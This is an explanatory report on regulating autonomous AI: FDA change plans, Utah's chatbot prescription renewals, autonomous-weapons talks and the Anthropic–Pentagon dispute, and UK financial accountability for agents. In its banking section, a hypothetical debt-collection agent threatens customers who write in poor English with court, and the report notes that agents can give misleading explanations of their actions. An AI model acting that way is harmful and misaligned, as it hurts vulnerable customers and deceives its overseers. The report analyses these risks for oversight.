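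The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. An earlier final version came out in December 2024, and Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that its title had widened from machine learning to AI in general. The FDA asks for three things, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system wants it to work with a second model of camera.

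1. **A description of the modifications.** The maker states that the software will accept images from this camera, for the same patients and the same disease.
2. **A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them.** The maker might promise to photograph 500 patients with both cameras, have experts grade the images, and release the update only if sensitivity and specificity stay above stated figures.
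3. **An impact assessment.** The maker explains what could go wrong and how the protocol deals with it. The new camera might show less of the retina, for instance, and so hide damage near the edge.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the update passes its tests, the maker can release it without another application. If the update fails, or the maker wants a change that isn't in the plan, the pre-approval doesn't apply. A plan generally has to stay within the device's intended use. The maker could not use the camera plan to start diagnosing glaucoma, even if the software had become good at it, because that is a different medical claim and needs its own evidence. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission.

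This is an anticipatory rule that gives permission. The FDA needs to know which change the maker intends and what result would be good enough, but it doesn't have to predict what the updated software will look like inside. Because the maker runs the tests, though, the plan is only as strong as the protocol. A careless protocol might allow each update to lose one percentage point of sensitivity from the previous version. After five updates, a system that started at 87% could fall to 82% without failing a test. Comparing every update with the original version would prevent this. Designers of certificates for AI agents face a similar problem when they decide which changes should require renewal.

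### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, with the power to suspend state rules for limited trials. In October 2025 it signed a one-year agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up, and the state's licensing division. The trial began in January 2026. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) described it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

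A patient proves their identity to Doctronic's chatbot and photographs the label of their medicine. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The price is $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

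The agreement limits the system's agency as well as its autonomy. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the software is allowed to renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new treatment or change a dose.

The limits on autonomy loosen in stages. The original terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required a doctor to review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision after it was made. After that, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month.

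The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later tightened the first stage, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. Press reports at the launch had already described a threshold for each class. Separate thresholds are an improvement because 250 successful renewals of blood pressure pills provide little evidence about renewing antidepressants. The office also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

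Even so, 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare mistakes. If doctors found no serious error in them, the formula that RAND used for cars would give 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 1.2%, or one in 83. The later spot checks are weaker still, because a doctor who reviewed 10% of renewals would see only about one in ten of the software's dangerous mistakes.

The signed agreement also has no numerical pass mark. It names the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum rate. The office, however, says that clinical trials under its scheme ordinarily have to meet a numerical agreement rate and that the agreed standards are public.

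### The results so far

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Figures released in May cover the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and TechTarget reports that reviewers judged 69% of these referrals appropriate.

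These figures can be roughly compared with those from the eye trial. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would approve 720, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of those approvals. It would refer the other 280, about 193 of them for good reason. If every disagreement marks a case that needed a doctor, then 258 cases needed one and the software referred 193, a sensitivity of about 75%. This is a harsh reading, because doctors also disagree with one another, and in the office's earlier update none of the reported disagreements carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Even so, 91% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because most renewals are routine and software that approved nearly everything would also agree with doctors most of the time.

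The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the office has started an independent review. Doctors were still checking every renewal when the company's chief executive spoke to the publication, so the trial had produced no evidence about how the system performs alone.

### What the doctors object to

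Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they cited the dangers of automatically renewing medicines that have side effects or interact with other drugs. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the board, said he and his colleagues had learned of the trial from the news.

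The state refused, and officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the normal standard of care. That was a good reason to keep collecting data in April, but it did not answer the objection to the later phases, when the software would act first and a doctor would review the renewal afterwards or not at all.

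Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, warned in the same article of serious risks if physicians have no input. However, Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks about rashes every time could be safer than a clinician who signs in a hurry. Nobody has yet compared the two in this trial, which would be more useful than measuring the rate of agreement.

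Responsibility is less clear than the state suggests. Each prescription carries a physician's name, and the office says the licensing standards for physicians are unchanged. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient, although patients can still sue.

The trial also raises a question of jurisdiction, because US states oversee doctors while the FDA oversees devices, including AI that directly affects medical decisions. Some experts think Doctronic's system counts as a device, and its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. As a result, Doctronic's chatbot, which decides on nearly 200 drugs,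 has an agreement with no fixed targets, even though software that looks for one eye disease went through a trial that had them.

Utah has since extended the approach to new prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes similar stages: a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, and then checks at least 10% each month. The medicines are less risky than many on Doctronic's list. Nolla also met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

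### Can advance approval cover a general-purpose model?

A change control plan works when the maker can specify the change in advance and test it against known answers. With a general-purpose model, the maker may be unable to do either. OpenAI could not have listed ChatGPT's unexpected skill at chess in such a plan. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model may not know what the supplier changed in the latest version.

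Regulators could still approve the task in advance and treat a new model as a planned change. For prescription renewals, the developer could keep a fixed set of past requests, including dangerous ones, and use a new model only if it referred at least as many of the dangerous cases as the old one. Doctronic's agreement has no such test. The company's proposal provides for regular updates and for training on clinical outcomes, but an update does not restart the count of 250, so the system that is eventually allowed to act independently may differ from the one that doctors reviewed at the start. The eye trial avoided this problem by locking the software.

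Testing a new model on a fixed set of cases would show whether it had become worse at prescription renewals, but would not reveal an unexpected ability or habit, such as persuading a worried patient to change their dose. Limits on agency are more useful against unexpected behaviour. For example, separate software can block every drug outside the approved list, whether or not anyone foresaw what the new model would do. The software cannot stop the model from giving bad advice in conversation, so someone still has to read a sample of the chats.

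Advance approval does not work for an assistant that answers any medical question. IDx-DR gives one of two answers about one disease, so experts can count its mistakes. Nobody can list the right answers for every symptom, patient and drug, and a plan that allowed "whatever the model learns next" would leave the regulator nothing to test. Each new medical use would need its own evidence, even if the model already had the ability, because success at one task is a poor guide to success at another. For example, a study co-written by Doctronic's founders found that the software's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. When the software began recommending prescription renewals in Utah, doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations.

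## Autonomous weapons: limits on selecting and attacking targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without further human input. Regulators can judge a self-driving car or a diagnostic program by how rarely it harms someone, but a weapon is supposed to do harm, so rules on weapons have to address whom it attacks and who made that choice. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to work out an international instrument within two years, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

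### Why the definition matters

The sensors detect features such as heat, shape or speed, and software compares them with a stored target profile, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains. The person who launches the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone that a pilot steers by video link falls outside the definition, even if software helps it navigate. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A French researcher quoted in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* counts the anti-personnel mine as an autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it.

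Some missile-defence systems fit the definition. Phalanx, a gun that protects warships, finds incoming missiles by radar and can fire at them by itself. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) says such systems have existed for at least forty years and cause little controversy, because they work within fixed parameters and shoot at munitions rather than people. But in March 2003 an American Patriot missile-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

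The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It looks for signals from enemy radar. Its maker calls it fully autonomous and has exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to Defense-Aerospace's 2020 summary of a report for the US Congress.

The American definition covers both Phalanx and the Harpy, since both can select and attack a target once activated. The same summary reports that Britain's definition required something like human-level understanding. Neither weapon has that, so a ban based on the British definition would have prohibited nothing that any army owned. A ban based on the American definition would have prohibited the guns that protect ships from missiles, which no navy would accept. Many governments therefore favour a broad definition with two tiers of rules,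 which prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

### Three ways to state the limit

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often assume it does. A commander who studies an air-defence site and sends a Harpy-like weapon over it may have exercised enough judgement before launch. The directive does not specify what level of judgement is appropriate, and American officials have defended the word "appropriate" because its meaning can vary between weapons.

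The directive's review procedure is more definite. Three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the military fields it. They consider whether realistic tests support the design, whether the weapon will finish or break off its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and whether it can comply with the law. Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review if they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it, and nobody outside the government approves the result.

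Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It usually means that the operator understands what the weapon will do, knows enough about the surroundings, and can intervene in time. "Meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate", so the more important difference is between "judgement" and "control". A commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, while control suggests that someone can still change what happens afterwards.

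The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, has proposed more concrete limits since 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict all others by type of target, by how long and over how large an area they operate, and by how closely a person supervises them. It would also keep them away from places with civilians.

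A working paper from the ICRC (2026) proposes banning systems "designed or used" to target humans directly and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A bridge becomes a military objective only when an army uses it or needs to cross it, and a target profile cannot capture those circumstances. The rules would allow Phalanx, and also a Harpy that attacks military radar if its operators limited the time and area of its search, but they would ban a drone that searches for human figures.

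### What an inspector could check

| Limit | Visible in the design | Visible only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Stored target profiles, and what the software attacks in tests | Whether crews load other profiles |
| Duration and area | Timers, location limits, fuel capacity | The limits a commander sets, and whether civilians are nearby |
| Predictability | Error rate in trials | Errors in conditions nobody tested |
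| Supervision | A working radio link and a way to abort | Whether the operator has the time and attention to abort |
| Appropriate judgement or meaningful control | Displays and controls that make it possible | Whether anyone exercised it |

Fuel is the easiest of these limits to check, because a munition with fuel for two hours cannot search for ten. An inspector could test whether the weapon attacks human figures, but target profiles are software, and the owner could load a new one the next day. Two drones with the same hardware might differ only in a setting that determines whether they wait for approval before attacking.

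Trials give some evidence of how predictable a weapon is. By the formula RAND used for cars, 300 error-free attacks on test targets would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. That holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will change them with decoys and camouflage.

Supervision is the hardest limit to judge from a weapon's design. Suppose one operator watches 20 munitions, and each gives ten seconds' warning before it attacks. If they find targets one at a time, the operator can probably check each target. If six find targets in the same ten seconds, most of those attacks will go ahead unchecked, even though every munition has an abort button.

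A drone's wreckage can show that it was able to select a target, but it is much weaker evidence of what the operators intended or whether they could have called off the attack. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A New York Times investigation, which Outlook India summarises, found that human operators had directed the drone towards the station and that it then used AI to select a target there, probably propane tanks. Specialists who examined the wreckage identified an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise objects.

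### The arguments over new limits

The law of war requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Software may be able to recognise a tank, but weighing civilian harm against military gain depends on the circumstances at the time. A commander can weigh these before launch, but the judgement goes out of date. If a school bus stops beside an enemy radar two hours later, a weapon that senses only radar signals will not detect the bus. This is a strong argument for limiting how long and over what area a weapon can operate, but a weaker one against a weapon that flies for two minutes over open sea.

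Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the weapons could be more precise than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) notes the claim that these weapons could improve compliance with the law, and Russia made a similar argument in Geneva in September 2026. But most of the precision comes from sensors and guidance, which an army can keep while a person approves the target. Autonomous weapons also have no public record like the one for Waymo's taxis, so outsiders cannot compare the weapons' mistakes with soldiers' mistakes.

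The military case for autonomous weapons is strongest where a human cannot approve each attack. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears three kilometres away will arrive in ten seconds. An enemy can also jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, which makes the drone useless. But neither problem requires a weapon that chooses which people to attack. The ICRC's limits would allow automatic defence against missiles and drones. A pilot can also pick a target while the link still works and let the software follow it from there. That would not help an army that wants drones to search for new targets deep inside a jammed area, so a ban would bring some military disadvantage.

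If two countries' autonomous weapons respond to each other faster than people can follow, a false alarm could turn into a battle, much as trading programs set off the flash crash of 2010. The Carnegie Endowment calls such an escalation a "flash war".

Accountability is a harder problem than precision. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, the commander may not have known what it would attack, and the programmer may not have foreseen the situation. The law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, and governments disagree about whether this leaves a gap that new rules must close. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert group, described the dispute in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Those who see no gap can point out that a state remains responsible for what its forces do, and that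 a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians may be at fault for that decision alone. This answer works well for compensation between states but less well for criminal trials, where prosecutors usually have to prove what a particular person knew or intended.

Another objection would apply even if the weapons made no mistakes. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". On this view, nobody should be killed for matching a profile unless another person has decided to kill them. An artillery shell cannot assess its victim either, but someone chose to fire it at that place and time. The objection supports a ban on weapons that target people but has almost no bearing on Phalanx, so it is narrower than many campaigners suggest.

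Existing law applies to every weapon and already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, but it doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a weapon's likely targets or how long the weapon may search for them. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Austria warned in September that without more specific rules, countries would develop many different national interpretations.

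Some analysts think the debate over autonomous weapons is too narrow. In this year's US-Israeli war against Iran, according to Arab News, American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day, and software increasingly helps to generate target lists. A single officer approving that many targets around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each. A rule on autonomous weapons would not cover such targeting, because a person formally makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some civilian systems but exempts military ones.

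### The expert group's text

The UN talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The 1995 laser protocol is a rare example of an anticipatory ban, because governments agreed to it before armies had widely adopted such lasers. It is also a design requirement, because it prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but not range-finders that might blind someone by accident.

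A group of government experts had three years to draft "elements" of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. It adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. According to in den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the law of war applies, and calls for human judgement and control. It also lists measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and to keep people responsible for its use.

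The definition takes the opposite approach to the laser protocol. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, in den Bosch said that it depends on what a system "is capable of" doing and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose. A manufacturer therefore could not escape the definition by calling a weapon defensive. He also explained an exception for a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers. If an officer has spotted three tanks on a road and sends a munition to destroy them, the exception should apply. If the officer tells it to attack any tank in the valley, the weapon selects the targets and the definition covers it. Whether the exception applies to the Zaporizhzhia strike would depend on whether the operators had picked out the propane tanks or only the petrol station.

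Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that in the last days the text lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It holds Russia and the United States, among others, responsible. One of the deleted paragraphs dealt partly with manufacturing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. He removed the paragraph and suggested that it could return in later negotiations.

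Without duties on design, a company could build and sell a weapon that no army could lawfully use, and the rules would apply to it only at the buyer's legal review or on the battlefield. The text keeps legal reviews, but each state carries out its own. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, or to keep "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use. Other governments may read the text differently, but if Türkiye's reading prevails, the ministry that orders a weapon will also decide whether it is acceptable.

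The wording on human control also moved towards the American position. The draft discussed in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is much closer to Directive 3000.09 than to the campaigners' phrase. The United States then sought more flexibility on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

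### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's 128 member states hold a review conference every five years and decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. At the 2021 conference, most countries wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the main opponents. The conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion in 2022.

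Support had grown by the time the Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without accepting limits on its own weapons.

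Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on "develop" instead.

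Under the compromise, reached early on 21 November, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, with a binding protocol as one possibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

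The new mandate goes further than the last one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule still applies, so the countries that refused to negotiate in November can block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. That treaty could be stricter, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia probably would not join. European countries have also recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

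### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A company that supplies AI to an army can also set limits by contract. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won an agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop either limit.

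In February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but objected that current models were too unreliable to run them. The department replied that it would follow the law and that a private supplier should not decide how the military operates. This is a serious objection, since nobody elected Anthropic and a contract is a poor place to settle public policy. But the department's alternative left the limit to the law and to Directive 3000.09, which permits fully autonomous weapons once senior officials have approved them.

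On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether a supplier may impose such limits.

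The dispute exposed two weaknesses in limits set by contract. The customer can switch suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. A contractual limit also covers only the models of the company that sets it. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried its software on a small onboard computer, and an army that can build such a drone doesn't need a contract with a frontier developer.

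## UK financial services: responsibility for agents a firm cannot fully predict

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, tells firms what results to achieve and holds each firm and certain named managers responsible if the firm falls short. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA intends to apply these existing duties to AI instead of writing new ones. The FCA sets no limit on how autonomous an AI agent may be. The difficulty is how to hold a firm responsible for an agent's behaviour when the firm could not have predicted it.

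### Who sets the goal and who chooses the means

Suppose a bank wants to reduce arrears (missed loan payments). Its staff used to follow a set procedure of sending a reminder after a week and phoning after a month. Now the bank gives an AI agent access to customer accounts and messages, and tells it to cut arrears by 10%. The agent decides whom to contact, what to write and when to offer a payment plan, and it changes its approach as results come in.

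*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the power to set the aim "goal autonomy" and the power to choose how to reach it "solution autonomy". The bank has kept goal autonomy and given the agent solution autonomy.

Suppose the agent finds that customers who write in poor English pay fastest when it threatens them with court. Without being asked to by anyone at the bank, it starts threatening those customers and offering payment plans to everyone else. Arrears fall by 12%, so the monthly figures look excellent.

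Reed and colleagues object to regulators treating an agent as one more employee, for whom the bank already answers, because an agent is harder to predict than a person. It may confuse correlation with cause or take risks that the bank would not. A manager can also ask an employee why she sent a letter, but an agent asked the same question may give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with what produced the letter.

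### How knowledge and control come apart

Regulation assumes that the responsible party knows the risks of its activity and can control them. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomy weakens this knowledge and control, and that a long supply chain divides what remains among several companies. In the arrears example, a developer trained the model, a software company turned it into a debt-collection agent, and the bank connected it to customer accounts. The developer may know that the model becomes pushy when people seem unsure, but not that anyone is using it on people in debt. The bank knows which of its customers are vulnerable but has never seen the developer's test results.

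Commercial secrecy hides some risks from firms. Other risks are unknown to everyone because they arise only when different companies' contributions are combined. A pushy model may do little harm until one company sets it to seek quick payment and another gives it access to people who owe money. The bank has control in the sense that it can switch the agent off at any time, but it has no reason to while arrears are falling.

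The bank also has a reason not to monitor the agent closely. If it reads the agent's messages, it will find the threats and may then have to answer to several regulators at once. A bank that monitors very little can plausibly say it didn't know. This is a good argument for duties that don't depend on what the firm knew.

### Duties to achieve a result

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In theory, the reason for a failure doesn't matter, so the bank failed the threatened customers because they had a bad outcome, even if nobody at the bank could have foreseen it.

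The Senior Managers and Certification Regime adds personal responsibility. Each senior manager has a written statement of what they are accountable for, and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area. The head of collections cannot blame the agent for a breach, but she can defend herself by showing that she had it tested, restricted what it could do and read the complaints. She therefore has to take reasonable care, while the bank has to achieve the required result.

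In practice, the bank's duty also moves closer to a duty of care. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm which followed it will only have to put things right for the future. Regulators mostly ask for governance, which means assessing risks, adding safeguards and monitoring. Governance can reduce a risk but rarely removes it, so a regulator will find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. This standard is fair to a careful bank, but a less predictable agent can do more harm despite the bank's diligence.

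In July 2026 the FCA published a review that it had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, used a five-step scale from academic research to find where existing rules come under strain. Applied to the arrears example, his assessment of the senior managers regime looks like this:

| Role of the bank's staff | What happens | How well the regime works |
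|---|---|---|
| Operator | Staff ask the AI to summarise a customer's file | Well |
| Collaborator | Staff and AI work out a payment plan together | Well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a plan and staff decide | Well, but staff may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | The AI prepares plans and messages, and staff authorise them | Oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | The AI acts within set limits and staff watch the results | Staff can hardly show meaningful control |

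No firm that responded to the review wanted to change this model of accountability, but firms wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Such guidance would help the head of collections. If Reed and colleagues are right about the effect of guidance, it would also soften the bank's own duty a little further.

Most firms do not seem to have reached the hardest cases yet. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

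### "The system decided" as a defence

The Dutch data protection authority has held that an organisation which deploys an automated scoring system and uses its output is responsible for the result. The Dutch tax authority had used such a system, which marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and the debt recovery that followed did them serious long-term damage. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The data protection authority rejected this argument, and a parliamentary report of December 2020 supported its approach.

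The bank's defence would probably fail for the same reason, since the bank chose to let the agent decide how to use customers' data. Italy's data protection authority took a similar position in March 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT for including personal data in its answers without a legal basis.

However, the Dutch system only scored people and did not choose its own methods. The ruling makes clear who is responsible, but it is less useful for detecting discrimination by an agent that may change its approach every week. The FCA's position is also less settled. Its earlier statements suggested that it would not accept autonomy as an excuse, but the Mills Review left the question to future reform of liability law.

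In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss propose attaching legal duties to the decision to delegate. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior human review would have to define the agent's authority in advance. This would partly reunite knowledge and control, because when the bank switches the agent on, it knows that it cannot predict what the agent will do, and it still has full control over what the agent is able to do.

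### Technical limits

For the same reason, Reed and colleagues think that a policy of reviewing the agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that firms must use technical controls to limit what it can decide. The bank could let the agent choose among reminders, phone appointments and payment plans of up to a year, while separate software blocked any message that mentioned court. Staff would have to approve any action that was expensive or hard to reverse.

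The block would not stop less obvious discrimination. The agent could offer payment plans less often to customers with poor English, and every message it sent would still be within the rules. The bank would notice only if it compared results between groups of customers. Limits also take away some of what the bank wanted from the agent. If the bank prescribes every step, the agent has no solution autonomy and the bank is back to its old procedure.

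In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Some of these products may need the FCA's authorisation at launch, and others may come to need it as they change.

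### Passing duties to suppliers

A bank can also try to control its suppliers by contract. The FCA's outsourcing rules already require firms to make sure a supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data and premises. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to financial firms. The bank in the example could similarly demand notice before the software company replaces the underlying model. But suppliers are likely to resist promising how an agent will behave, because they cannot predict it either. The bank also has to know what information to ask for.

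Since 2023 the law has allowed the Treasury to bring important suppliers under direct supervision (HM Treasury, 2024). It can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Designated companies must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with different scenarios and rehearse their response to incidents. The first four, from the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups, came under the regime on 13 July 2026 (FIN., *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). Linklaters expects more to follow (*UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026). Banks keep their own duties to manage the risk from these suppliers.

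The Treasury chose the four for their cloud and other technology services, and none is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model suppliers to become candidates once financial firms depend on them. Even then, the regime would fit the arrears example badly because it deals with disruption. It would clearly be relevant if an outage stopped the agent at 20 banks, but the agent that threatened customers did so while running without interruption.

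The FCA's powers under the regime now cover only systemic problems, and Mills recommended that it consider asking the government to extend them. In October Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator wanted to make full use of its existing powers first.

Direct supervision of suppliers also requires expertise that the regulators may not have. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, suggest requiring the big AI providers to analyse system-wide risks themselves, since their staff understand the technology best. That would leave suppliers to judge risks they helped to create.

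### Supervision while agents are running

Regulators mostly review what firms report after the event. Mills proposes that the FCA build AI tools to monitor results across many firms in near real time, because some faults are too small for any one firm to notice.

Suppose 30 banks use the same arrears agent, and each handles 2,000 cases a month. Normally 2% of cases go wrong, which is 40 per bank. An update to the model then makes the agent mishandle one more case in every 500. Each bank now sees about 44 bad cases, but nobody investigates because the number typically varies by about six through chance. Across the 30 banks, the total rises from 1,200 to 1,320. That total typically varies by only about 34 through chance, so a regulator with the combined figures would have good reason to investigate the update.

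This works only if banks record bad outcomes in the same way and send the data promptly. The FCA's tools could also share a weakness with the agents they monitor. If both ran on the same model, the FCA's tool might miss problems in the messages the bank's agent wrote. Mills would keep human supervisors in charge of decisions to intervene, but this helps only when a tool has flagged a problem.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is putting six of Mills's seven recommendations into practice. It is developing an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions, and tools to oversee 60,000 firms on money laundering from 2028. Both projects cover only particular groups of firms, so they fall well short of the market-wide monitoring that Mills proposed.

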